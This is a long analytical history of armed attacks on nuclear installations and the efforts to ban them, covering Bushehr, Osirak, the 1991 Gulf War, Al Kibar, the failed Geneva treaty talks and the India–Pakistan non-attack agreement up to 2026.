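Iraq first seriously tested the resolutions on 24 March 1984, five months after RES/407, when its aircraft attacked the nuclear power station that Iran was building at Bushehr with West German help. Iraq attacked the site at least six more times by 1988 and wrecked large parts of the plant. Fuhrmann attributes the raids to a wider campaign against Iran's industry and economy. Unlike Osirak, Bushehr was a power station, the kind of site that Article 56 names, although neither country had joined Protocol I.

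International bodies hardly reacted. The Security Council passed resolutions about the war as a whole but did not condemn the raids. The General Conference had promised in RES/444 to examine any armed attack on a peaceful installation, but Iran's appeals led to no concrete action. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, said the nuclear material at Bushehr was no significant hazard to the public. The same was arguably true of Osirak, but the Security Council had responded to its destruction with a unanimous vote within two weeks.

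The comparison is useful because both reactors were unfinished and belonged to members of the NPT, and Iraq did more damage at Bushehr than Israel had done at Tuwaitha. Governments reacted differently partly for a legal reason. Israel had attacked a country it was not fighting at the time, whereas Iraq and Iran were already at war, so another air raid did not raise the question of who had started the fighting. But the General Conference had made no exception for wartime, and few of the governments that voted for its resolutions held Iraq to them.

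Iraq also had better diplomacy. It kept demanding condemnation of Israel for Osirak while its own aircraft were attacking Bushehr. At the 1985 NPT review conference, Iraq proposed a text against Israel, and Iran insisted on mentioning the Iraqi raids. The dispute threatened to prevent agreement on a document until the delegates attached both countries' statements to the end of it. The norm failed badly here, if the measure is whether third parties condemn an attack regardless of who commits it.

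### The Gulf War of 1991

In January 1991 the United States led a coalition to drive Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, with the Security Council's authority to use "all necessary means". Its aircraft bombed Tuwaitha repeatedly. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iraq's two operating reactors "are both gone". Both were small research reactors, the larger about 5 megawatts, which limited the possible release of radioactive material. But American aircraft had now bombed fuelled reactors, something Begin had said no Israeli government could contemplate, and Powell announced it as a success. Britain's prime minister, John Major, openly listed nuclear sites among the targets.

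Four months before the bombing, the General Conference had declared in RES/533 that the Security Council would have to act if anyone attacked a safeguarded facility. But this attack came during a war that the Council itself had authorised. Under the wording that the United States had proposed in 1982, that authorisation would arguably have made the bombing acceptable. Lawyers still dispute whether destroying reactors had anything to do with freeing Kuwait. American officials said that their government had "made no commitments" to spare nuclear facilities and had not joined Protocol I.

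The IAEA's director general mentioned the bombing to the Board of Governors in February 1991. According to his report to the General Conference that August, the Board did not discuss it then or in the following months. Iraq, which had its own secrets to protect, did not push for a discussion either. While the air raids continued, it refused to tell the agency what had become of its nuclear material.

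The agency responded differently to a danger in Europe the same year. When fighting broke out in Yugoslavia, there were reports of threats to the Krško nuclear power station in Slovenia. On 4 July 1991 the agency's acting director general wrote to the Yugoslav president to ask for confirmation that no military action would endanger the plant. Four days later the foreign ministry assured him that the plant's safety was a continuing concern, and no damage was reported. Krško was a working power reactor in the middle of Europe, and Yugoslavia had joined Protocol II, so both the risk of spreading radioactive contamination and a binding treaty were reasons for restraint. One exchange of letters cannot show which reason mattered, or whether anyone had intended to attack.

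Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the war, but according to Fuhrmann they came nowhere near it. In January 1993, after the war, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, near Baghdad, to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors.

### Did the Osirak raid slow Iraq down?

Governments want to keep the option of bombing nuclear sites partly if it works, and Osirak is the case they usually cite. Supporters of the raid argue that it destroyed Iraq's only large reactor, and with it Iraq's means of making plutonium in quantity. France did not replace the reactor, and Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait nine years after the raid. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in 1991, thanked Ivry for making the Gulf War easier.

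Critics think the raid gave Iraq a stronger motive to build nuclear weapons and a better method. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites two of these critics, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Richard Betts (*The Osirak Fallacy*, 2006). On this view, Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which needs no reactor and is easier to hide. Inspectors discovered the programme's size only after the 1991 war. Fuhrmann notes that some sites escaped the bombing that year partly because the Americans did not know about them.

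The later discoveries support the critics' claim that Iraq tried harder and more secretly to build a bomb after 1981. But they do not show that Iraq would have forgone nuclear weapons if Israel had not attacked Osirak. A government that deceived inspectors for a decade might also have found a way to misuse an inspected reactor. The raid closed one route to a bomb and probably sped up work on another. Nobody can establish the net delay, because it depends on what Iraq would have done with a working Osirak.

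The same discoveries weakened the General Conference's case for protecting inspected sites. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme while the IAEA was certifying the material Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites.

### Al Kibar, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that it had been a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help and not yet fuelled. Syria was a party to the NPT but had told the IAEA nothing about the building.

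Israel had defended the Osirak raid in public from the start. This time it refused to comment and stopped Israeli journalists from reporting the attack. It admitted in October that it had struck something in Syria but did not say what. Syria complained to the UN that Israel had violated its airspace and dropped munitions, but claimed there had been no damage and did not ask for a Security Council meeting. Syria then bulldozed the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

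Iran, Russia and North Korea criticised the strike soon afterwards, and most other governments kept quiet. The Security Council did not discuss it even after the American briefing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticised the United States for withholding its information and Israel for bombing before his inspectors could check the site. He said he was horrified by how little protest there had been.

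Fuhrmann reports that some observers took this silence to mean that other governments secretly welcomed the strike. That is plausible, but governments also had little to respond to, because neither Israel nor Syria would say what had happened and the facts came out only seven months after the attack. Syria could not complain about losing the reactor without admitting that it had hidden it. Israel's secrecy made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, so it was not necessarily a sign of shame. Al Kibar also had a weak claim to protection under the IAEA's texts, because it was not under safeguards and its purpose was probably not peaceful.

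### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case they found between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The earliest cases date from the Second World War, when the Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps tested whether fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds states back, and found little support for either. They found instead that attacks depended on how threatened the attacker felt. States were more likely to strike or plan a strike when they had fought the target state before, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged.

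The estimated effect of past violent conflict is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and a 2020 reproduction of Fuhrmann and Kreps with their data and code gave the same figure. But the sample is small. Fuhrmann counts little more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone attacked the nuclear facilities or materials of a state without nuclear weapons, and several of those come from one war. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* introduces a newer dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that they have become more frequent overall.

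Some individual decisions fit less well with the finding about condemnation. In the 1980s Indian leaders considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Fuhrmann reports that they held back partly because they feared "the international community would condemn us". A dataset of strikes and serious plans counts India's deliberations as interest in attacking, but the fear of condemnation mattered later, when leaders were deciding whether to go ahead. Condemnation may therefore do little to stop governments from planning attacks but still stop some of them from carrying those plans out.

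In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Al Kibar. Bush thought the mission would be easy for his air force but refused. Bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification, he wrote in his memoir, "would create severe blowback". He gave no sign of thinking that reactors deserved special protection. Israel then bombed the site without warning or justification and met almost none of the reaction Bush had feared.

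## The failed Geneva talks on a treaty against attacks, 1979–1992

The IAEA's members kept calling for a binding rule, but that was a job for the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiate arms control treaties. Its members took up attacks on nuclear installations during talks on radiological weapons, which no country had. They discussed the subject from 1980 to 1992 without agreeing on a treaty.

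### From a weapon to an act

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union gave the Conference, then called the Committee on Disarmament, a joint draft of the main elements of a treaty to ban such weapons. Horibe (2023), in *Multilateral Negotiations on a Treaty for the Prohibition of Armed Attacks*, a Japanese history of the talks, explains that nobody was planning to build one and the two governments wanted to ensure that nobody would. Armies also had little use for such a weapon. Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, an account by a former secretary of the Conference, notes that it would disable enemy soldiers very slowly, leaving them time to retaliate, and would contaminate ground that the attacker's own troops might need to cross.

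Many delegations thought the draft addressed the wrong problem. The two superpowers had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads between them, and both Japan and the neutral and non-aligned states of the Group of 21 considered nuclear disarmament far more urgent. Sweden, then a member of that group, argued that radiological war was a real danger but would come from attacks on nuclear installations. Reactors and waste stores already held large amounts of radioactive material, so an attacker would not need a special weapon to spread it. Sweden wanted the treaty to name "the main source of radiological warfare, i.e. attacks on nuclear installations", a phrase quoted in the West German working paper *Issues Relating to a Prohibition of Attacks Against Nuclear Facilities* (1982).

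The superpowers' approach did not cover attacks on nuclear installations. A negotiating text from 1983 defined a radiological weapon as a device or material "specifically designed" to cause harm by spreading radioactivity. An ordinary high-explosive bomb does not meet that definition, even if it hits a reactor.

Sweden also thought Article 56 of Protocol I was too weak, because it covered only a short list of sites and made an exception for those that supplied power to the military. In June 1981, three months after Sweden set out its case in a memorandum, Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, and other members of the Group of 21 began pressing for a ban on attacks. The raid made the subject urgent, but it didn't fit the idea of radiological war well, because the reactor held no fuel.

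### Two subjects and forty vetoes

The Conference had 40 members in 1980 and took every decision by consensus, including the yearly decision to set up working groups, so any member could stop the work. The superpowers and their allies wanted a quick treaty on radiological weapons and insisted on handling attacks separately. The Group of 21 did not want a treaty that banned only a non-existent weapon, and insisted on including attacks. Negotiators called this dispute "linkage". By 1982 it threatened to deadlock the talks, according to the Committee on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on Radiological Weapons* (1982).

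Several governments looked for a compromise, but proposals from Japan and West Germany did not settle the dispute. Japan, which had 26 nuclear power reactors and was alarmed by the Osirak raid, proposed putting the ban on attacks in an optional protocol, so that a state could join the weapons treaty without accepting the ban. West Germany preferred a separate agreement, with a clause in the weapons treaty that committed its members to start negotiating that agreement soon.

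In 1983 the members split the work between two groups. Group A, with an American chairman, took radiological weapons, and Group B, with a Soviet chairman, took attacks on nuclear facilities. They agreed to this only by postponing the question of linkage until the end of the year, and one country announced that it would not take part in Group B. In 1984 they could not agree to split the work again. Sweden then tried to merge the two subjects in its *Proposals for parts of a treaty prohibiting radiological weapons* (1984), which would have banned any hostile release of radioactive material, whether from a special weapon or a bombed reactor. Many delegations liked the idea, but the United States replied that it revived the linkage problem without solving it. Britain also opposed a single treaty, as did the Soviet Union and its allies until June 1985, when they said they could accept either one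 treaty or two.

The members went back to two groups in 1987 and kept them until 1992. Most of the detailed drafting on attacks dates from these years.

### Which installations to protect

By 1983 delegations had suggested at least five options for what the ban should cover: all nuclear facilities, all those in developing countries without nuclear weapons, only civilian ones, only civilian ones above a certain size, or only those under IAEA safeguards. The official records usually credit such ideas to "some delegations", so it is often impossible to tell which governments proposed them.

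The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of Contact Group B* (1990) contains the draft clauses as of that July. One version would have protected every facility that handled nuclear material. Another would have protected only listed types of facility above certain thresholds, and the delegates had written down two possible figures for most of these. They set the thresholds for stores and plants by radioactive contents, in becquerels (one becquerel is one atomic decay per second).

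| Type of facility | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor that has started up and is not decommissioned | 1 megawatt of heat | 10 megawatts of heat | All large power reactors at either figure; many more research reactors at the lower one |
| Spent-fuel store | 10^17 becquerels | 10^18 becquerels | Roughly one large dry cask or more at the lower figure; a few years' fuel from a large reactor at the higher one |
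| Reprocessing plant | 10^17 becquerels | 10^18 becquerels | Any commercial plant |
| Waste store | 10^17 becquerels | 10^18 becquerels | Large stores of high-level waste, but not ordinary low-level dumps |
| Gamma-ray source | 6 × 10^16 becquerels × MeV | 10^17 becquerels × MeV | The largest plants for sterilising medical supplies, but not hospital machines |

The figures for spent fuel are for fuel that has cooled for about ten years, when a tonne typically holds between 1 and 2 × 10^16 becquerels. The unit for gamma-ray sources is the number of decays per second multiplied by the energy of the gamma rays in millions of electronvolts (MeV). The lower threshold for stores is sensible because a store below it could not release more caesium-137 than the Chernobyl accident, which released a little under 10^17 becquerels.

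These thresholds would have done little to protect the reactors that states had bombed. Osirak, at 40 megawatts, was large enough to qualify, but it had not started up when Israel bombed it, and neither had Bushehr when Iraq attacked it. The larger of the two Iraqi research reactors that American aircraft destroyed in 1991, at about 5 megawatts, would have met the lower threshold but not the higher one. Protection that began only at start-up would still have given a rival reason to attack before then, the same deadline that Israel's leaders had described in 1981.

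The list did not include enrichment plants, though someone suggested adding them. They could never have reached the thresholds for stores, because 10^17 becquerels of natural uranium would weigh about four million tonnes, more than the world has ever mined. The negotiators would have had to write a separate rule for them.

One delegation objected to having any criteria because it thought they were incompatible with the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Presumably, it worried that a list of protected sites could imply that a state was free to attack the rest. The objection has some merit, but Article 56 also lists particular sites, and the general rules still protect the others.

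### Peaceful sites and military ones

Most of the discussion concerned civilian facilities, and delegates agreed early on that a ban would not cover nuclear-powered warships and submarines. They disagreed about whether it should cover land-based reactors that make plutonium for weapons. A damaged military reactor contaminates the countryside as badly as a civilian one, so a treaty meant to prevent contamination would have no reason to exclude it. But a government is unlikely to promise never to attack the reactors that supply plutonium for an enemy's nuclear weapons.

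IAEA safeguards offered a way to identify peaceful facilities, and the 1990 draft had three competing clauses about them. One made continued safeguards an essential part of proving that a site was peaceful, another made them the sole test, and the third treated them as irrelevant to whether states were complying with the treaty. Someone also pointed out that safeguards show that nuclear material is in peaceful use, which does not quite prove that the facility is peaceful. Horibe thinks that a treaty to protect peaceful nuclear development would have appealed to members of the NPT but been hard for non-members to accept. Israel, India and Pakistan were outside the NPT and had unsafeguarded facilities.

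### Any attack, or only one that releases radiation

Two of the draft clauses on scope would have banned attacks on protected facilities, and one of these would also have banned threats of attack. A third would have banned releasing radioactive material by attacking such facilities. All three applied "under any circumstances", so none had an exception like the one in Article 56.

The third clause came closest to the original subject, weapons of mass destruction, and some delegations saw it and the thresholds as a consistent package. But it was weaker in one respect than Article 56, which forbids attacks that *may* cause a release. Under the third clause, a pilot who bombed a running reactor would apparently not have violated the treaty if the containment building held.

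A ban that depended on whether an attack released radioactive material would also have protected some countries better than others. Horibe cites the lawyer Burrus Carnahan, who noted that Western reactors generally had concrete containment that could take considerable battle damage before radioactive material escaped, while many Soviet and East European reactors did not. An enemy could therefore have argued that it was free to bomb a West German reactor but not a Soviet one, which would have made the ban hard for Western governments to accept.

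Other clauses in the draft were much broader, defining an attack as any act by a state that directly or indirectly damaged a facility, interrupted its operation or injured its staff. Cutting the power lines to a reactor would count, even if its backup generators worked. This definition would protect a plant's off-site power, but it would also bar air forces from attacking much of the surrounding grid.

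That was a military concession. The IAEA reported in 1991 that Group B was looking for common ground between avoiding mass destruction and not creating "undue military advantages". West Germany had raised a related problem in 1982. It thought accidental hits on nuclear sites were more likely than deliberate ones, and that only protective zones free of military targets could fully prevent them. But in a small country with many reactors, such zones might cover a substantial part of the territory and become sanctuaries. West Germany doubted that states could set up the zones soon and suggested improving the existing ban on attacks instead.

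### A register and markings

Under the draft, a government that wanted a facility protected would send the facility's type, technical details and exact location to the UN Secretary-General, who would keep a register and give every member a copy so that their air forces would know which sites to spare. The government would pay the costs. Delegates disagreed about whether the Secretary-General should add a site on request or first check the details, using IAEA documents or a visit by experts. Checking would make it harder to register an arms depot as a waste store, but it would leave a site unprotected until the check was finished.

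Marking registered sites was optional. A state that believed another had broken the treaty could complain to the Secretary-General, who would send a fact-finding mission and report to the members. They could then meet to decide what to do, but the draft specified no penalties.

### Why the talks stopped

Group B held seven meetings in 1990, but two years later negotiators still had not agreed on which facilities to protect. In 1992 the Conference's members were busy finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Conference on Disarmament (1992) told the General Assembly that its other committees had cut back their work. The committee on radiological weapons met four times that year. It recommended that the Conference re-establish it in 1993 and give it guidance on how to organise its work, but the Conference never did. Once the chemical treaty was complete, governments wanted to move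 on to other subjects, including a ban on nuclear tests.

One explanation for the failure is that powerful states wanted to remain free to strike. The United States had refused to ratify Protocol I, partly because of Article 56. In 1989 it voted against an Iraqi draft resolution at the UN on attacks against nuclear facilities, saying it had not concluded that such attacks needed further legal restrictions. On 24 January 1991 the Conference re-established the committee on radiological weapons, a week into the air war in which American aircraft bombed Iraq's reactors. A treaty that covered those reactors and had no exceptions would have forbidden at least some of the raids.

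But the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The United States also said the Conference should keep discussing attacks, and Horibe finds that no member denied the need for stronger rules. The Soviet Union, which had as many nuclear weapons as any other country, became more flexible in 1985, but the talks still failed.

The other explanation is procedural. Under the consensus rule, linking the two treaties let each side hold up the one the other wanted, and members spent years arguing about how many groups to have. The failure of the talks on radiological weapons supports this explanation, because that treaty would not have required any government to give up a weapon it possessed. Zaleski reports that the draft on those weapons was well advanced in 1992, but that members still could not agree on its scope and definitions. Ryukichi Imai, Japan's ambassador to the Conference, favoured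 an international principle against attacks but warned in 1987 that the legal and technical details could become unmanageable.

Procedure can't fully explain the failure, though, because the same members completed the far more complicated Chemical Weapons Convention under the same consensus rule. The major powers wanted that convention, but they never wanted a treaty on attacks enough to settle the linkage dispute or accept a list of sites they could not bomb. It seems likely that procedure made the treaty on attacks easy to block and that military interests gave a few governments little reason to stop blocking it.

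### Attempts at revival

In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had raised fears of terrorists with "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, Germany proposed that the Conference look again at radiological weapons. Germany warned against simply continuing the work of 1992, but nothing came of the proposal. Further discussions from 2006 were inconclusive, and by 2011 Zaleski was suggesting that members seriously consider whether to keep the item on their agenda. The General Assembly kept adopting versions of a 1988 resolution for decades, asking the Conference to cover the dumping of radioactive waste in any treaty on radiological weapons, although no such treaty was being negotiated.

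The Conference has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996, so Horibe doubts that it could produce a rule against attacks and suggests regional or bilateral agreements instead. VCDNP's *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a paper from a research centre in Vienna, also recommends such agreements as an interim step, along with stronger non-binding commitments. African states had already signed a treaty in 1996 that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone and banned attacks on nuclear installations there. They had less to give up than the members of the Conference, because only South Africa had nuclear power reactors and no African state was planning to bomb them.

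## The India–Pakistan non-attack agreement, 1988 to 2026

On 31 December 1988, while the Geneva talks were stalling, India and Pakistan, both outside the NPT, signed a treaty of three short articles. It bans attacks on each other's nuclear installations, including enrichment plants, with no exception for military use. Each country has given the other a list of its sites every January since 1992. Neither is confirmed to have deliberately attacked the other's nuclear sites, though in 2025 a stray Indian drone may have hit hills where Pakistan reportedly keeps nuclear missiles.

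### Kahuta and the promise of 1985

Israel's raid on Osirak alarmed Pakistan, which was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024), the fullest study of the treaty, describes intelligence reports between 1982 and 1985 that India might bomb Pakistan's enrichment plants, alone or with Israel or the Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Indian leaders did consider a raid on Kahuta. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Bombay (now Mumbai). Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, said that an attack would lead to a wider war.

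Pakistan was also acquiring American F-16 fighters. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024), a paper by one Pakistani and one Indian scholar, says that Pakistan made a visible show of its air power in 1984 after reports of a joint Indian and Israeli plan against Kahuta. India in turn feared that the F-16s could reach its own nuclear installations, so by the mid-1980s both countries had installations at risk.

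On 17 December 1985 Zia and the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, promised at a joint press conference not to attack each other's nuclear installations. India's foreign minister told parliament that the aim was to reassure Pakistan. A year later India held Brasstacks, a huge military exercise that revived Pakistani fears of an attack on its nuclear sites. Akhtar and Neog think the crisis may have added political momentum, but it cannot have been the origin of the treaty, because the two leaders had already made their promise and diplomats had started drafting.

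The United States encouraged India and Pakistan to reach an agreement because the Reagan administration wanted them to cooperate against the Soviet presence in Afghanistan, and the fear of air raids kept hindering that cooperation. In a 1986 paper that Mehmood quotes, the National Security Council hoped to turn the spoken promise not to attack nuclear installations into a formal arrangement and to add a deal against making or testing nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan accepted only the formal arrangement on attacks.

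The main dispute in the talks was over Pakistan's request for a clause on regular contacts to oversee the agreement. India called the clause redundant and suspected that Pakistan would use it to introduce mutual inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed. Pakistan gave way in June 1988. The foreign secretaries signed the treaty in Islamabad that December, while Rajiv Gandhi was visiting Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto.

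### What the three articles require

Article I, in the copy that NTI publishes, forbids each country to carry out, encourage or join in, even indirectly, "any action aimed at causing" harm to a nuclear installation in the other. The ban on encouraging an attack mattered to Pakistan, which feared that Israel might raid it with Indian help. Dalton (2017) points out in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement* that this ban could also apply to a government that incites militants to attack a reactor. The words "aimed at" limit Article I to deliberate acts, so an accidental hit is not a violation.

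The article then defines an installation to include power and research reactors, plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing, any other site with nuclear fuel or material "in any form", and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material. Unlike the Geneva drafts, the definition sets no threshold of radioactivity. It also doesn't require a site to have a peaceful purpose or be under IAEA safeguards. Kahuta, where Pakistan made uranium for bombs, therefore has the same protection as a power station, whereas Article 56 of Protocol I would have protected only the power station.

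Mehmood lists the status of sites under construction among the questions that the treaty leaves open. Dalton thinks a government need not declare a plant until the plant contains nuclear material. If the ban on attacks also starts only then, a rival has the same reason to strike early that Israel had at Osirak.

Article II requires each country to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and whenever there is a change. Article III deals with ratification. The treaty does not provide for inspections, penalties, a procedure for settling disputes or a forum for raising suspicions. In 1999 the two governments recognised that they needed a body to review all their arms control agreements. They discussed it between 2004 and 2008 but never set it up.

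### The exchange every 1 January

The treaty came into force on 27 January 1991, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Every New Year's Day since 1992, the two countries have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations. The ministry in Islamabad gives Pakistan's list to a representative of the Indian High Commission, and at the same time India's foreign ministry gives its list to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The governments announce each exchange but keep the lists secret.

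Only the 1999 lists have become public. They gave coordinates only in degrees and minutes, and one minute of latitude is nearly 2 kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave the position of a nearby town instead. Mehmood calculates that a reader could locate an installation only to within a radius of 3 to 6 kilometres, an area of up to 113 square kilometres.

This vagueness answers one criticism of the treaty, that the lists could help an enemy plan a surprise attack. A missile crew would need much more precise coordinates, and would probably get them from satellite images. But vague coordinates are less useful for preventing accidental strikes. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces load the listed positions into their weapons and war plans as places to avoid. Outsiders can't check this because the plans are secret. The precaution would also work only if commanders kept away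 from the whole area around each point.

### Whether the lists include military sites

Sources disagree about whether the lists cover only civilian facilities. NTI and *Explained*, an account of the treaty by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, describe them as lists of civilian facilities. Mehmood writes that they do not distinguish between peaceful and military sites.

The text of the treaty supports Mehmood, since it never mentions civilian use. It is harder to establish which sites the governments declare. Dalton cites Indian and Pakistani analysts who suspect that each country has left one enrichment plant off its list, which implies that they believe other enrichment plants are listed. Dalton is almost certain that neither country declares its warhead storage sites, because hiding them protects them from a first strike. The lists most likely include civilian sites and some of the plants that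 produce material for weapons, but not the weapons stores, though this is an inference for every year except 1999.

Each side has doubted the other's list from the beginning. In January 1992, a week after the first exchange, a news agency quoted anonymous Pakistani officials as saying India had omitted important sites. In 2017 Pakistani officials accused India of building a secret nuclear city, apparently at Challakere in southern India. India did not yet have to declare the site, on Dalton's reading, because the rumoured plant contained no nuclear material.

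Mehmood argues that an incomplete list is not a violation, because Article II lets each government decide which sites to include. That reading is generous, since Article II refers to a country's "nuclear installations and facilities" and Article I defines those words very broadly. But both governments behave as if they had this discretion, and according to Mehmood neither has ever publicly accused the other of breaking Article II.

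It is also unclear whether an undeclared site loses its protection. Article I covers any installation in the other country and does not mention the lists, so on a plain reading a secret plant is protected too. But a government that had concealed a plant would find it awkward to complain about an attack on it, as Syria found after the bombing of Al Kibar.

### From Kargil to Balakot

In May 1998, days after India tested nuclear weapons and hours before Pakistan did, Pakistan's foreign ministry summoned the Indian High Commissioner over reports that India and Israel were about to attack Pakistan's nuclear sites, and warned of the consequences. India replied that it stood by its agreements, and named this one. Israel also denied any such plan, and the United States concluded that an attack was unlikely. The treaty gave India an existing promise to repeat, but it did not prevent the alarm, which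 came after the two countries had exchanged lists of their nuclear sites seven times. This counts against Mehmood's claim that the treaty "laid to rest" the fear of attacks on such sites.

The two countries fought over the heights of Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. They massed troops along their border in 2001 and 2002, after gunmen attacked India's parliament. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan, and Pakistan responded with its own air strikes. Neither side attacked a nuclear installation in any of these crises, and they exchanged lists each January, including in 2002, when both armies were mobilised.

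These were fairly easy tests of the agreement. The Kargil fighting stayed in the mountains, the mobilisation of 2001–02 did not lead to war, and the air strikes of 2019 were brief. Neither air force tried to destroy the other country's bases or industry, so neither had much occasion to hit a reactor.

The treaty's record still compares well with those of other agreements between the two countries. In September 2026, after an Indian and a Pakistani warship collided in the Arabian Sea, India accused Pakistan of breaching a 1991 agreement on military exercises (Hindustan Times, *India protests Pakistan warship collision*, 2026). India is evidently willing to allege a breach publicly when it believes one has occurred.

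### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India suspended its part in the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers. Pakistan then claimed the right to suspend all bilateral agreements with India, according to The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other’s nuclear installations*. Taken literally, this claim covered the ban on attacking nuclear sites.

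Fighting lasted from 7 to 10 May, and this time India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan. One was at Sargodha, about 10 kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly keeps nuclear missiles. Pakistani media showed smoke rising from the hills, and Indian social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear store. On 12 May Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, thanked a reporter for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation. He added, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there", according to Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*.

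A document then spread online that appeared to show the Pakistani government confirming a radiation leak. *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake*, a fact-check by India's Alt News, showed that it was forged. On 15 May, The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) reported the IAEA's reply that, based on the information it had, there had been no leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. This rebutted the claim of a leak but left open whether something had hit the hills. A small explosion on a hillside above a tunnel would release no radioactive material, and the IAEA does not inspect Pakistan's weapons sites.

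In August 2026, Anil Chauhan, who had been India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, repeated that India had not targeted the Kirana Hills, but said it had sent loitering munitions to the area. These drones circle until they detect a target, in this case radars around Sargodha, and then dive into it. They last about two hours, and one that finds no target comes down wherever it is. "It must have come and hit one of those hills," he said, according to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility*. Chauhan was guessing at the cause of the smoke, although NDTV presented his remark as confirmation of a strike. In DNA's *Operation Sindoor*, a fuller report of the same talk, he says this "could be one of the reasons".

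If Chauhan is right, India did not break the treaty, because the drone's operators did not aim at a nuclear installation. But they sent armed drones to search for radars next to a suspected weapons store, and those drones might come down anywhere. Either Pakistan had not declared the site, or the Indian planners did not treat the surrounding area as off limits. Bharti's claim of ignorance fits the first possibility, although he was probably being sarcastic.

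Both Indian officers were careful to deny a deliberate strike, even while India openly celebrated its attacks on air bases. This is some evidence of a norm, or at least of a wish not to appear to have attacked a nuclear arsenal. The Pakistani government seems to have had little interest in a dispute. According to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026), Pakistan stayed quiet about the hills for more than a year. Complaining might have meant confirming what was inside them. On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, the two governments exchanged lists on schedule.

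### Why the agreement has lasted

The exchange of lists has probably survived because it requires so little of either government. It takes two short meetings a year, limits no weapons, and lets each government decide what to reveal. Stopping it would alarm the other side for no gain. The exchange also slightly improves both governments' reputations abroad. Mehmood believes signing the agreement helped them avoid American sanctions in 1989, and both have since wanted to be recognized as responsible nuclear powers.

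The yearly exchange of facility lists takes little effort and would not stop a government that badly wanted to bomb a facility, so the absence of attacks needs a different explanation. Fear of retaliation is a strong candidate. India did not attack Kahuta in the early 1980s, after Pakistan had threatened the facilities in Bombay but before the two countries had an agreement. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that such fears restrain attackers in general, but probably few attackers have received such a specific threat.

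Akhtar and Neog emphasise the two countries' shared understanding that an attack could be catastrophic. Both are densely populated, and wind could carry fallout from a burning reactor across the border. This is a good reason to spare power stations, but a weaker one to spare an enrichment plant, which would spread little radiation. If India had attacked the enrichment plant at Kahuta, the worst contamination would have come from Pakistan's retaliation against the reactors in Bombay, so the fear of fallout was largely a fear of retaliation.

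The desire to strike has also faded. In 1982, a raid on Kahuta might have delayed Pakistan's first bomb. Now each country has roughly 170 warheads, by the 2024 estimates Mehmood cites, and destroying one plant would eliminate none of them. Military planners might still be tempted to strike warhead stores, which are probably not on the lists the two countries exchange. Dalton expects that in an escalating war both sides would attack facilities connected with nuclear weapons, regardless of the agreement.

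Dalton accepts that the treaty may have eased fears of a raid at first, but thinks it has become "merely symbolic", with no verification and with weapons sites missing from the lists. It probably mattered most in its early years. In the late 1980s neither country had openly declared a nuclear arsenal, so a promise that covered Kahuta addressed the actual danger. Mehmood thinks the treaty still has military benefits, such as letting both countries spend less on air defences around their nuclear sites, but gives little direct evidence. Fear of retaliation and the lack of a motive to attack could account for most of the restraint since 1998. The treaty has never faced a crisis in which one side had a strong military reason to destroy a site on the other's list.

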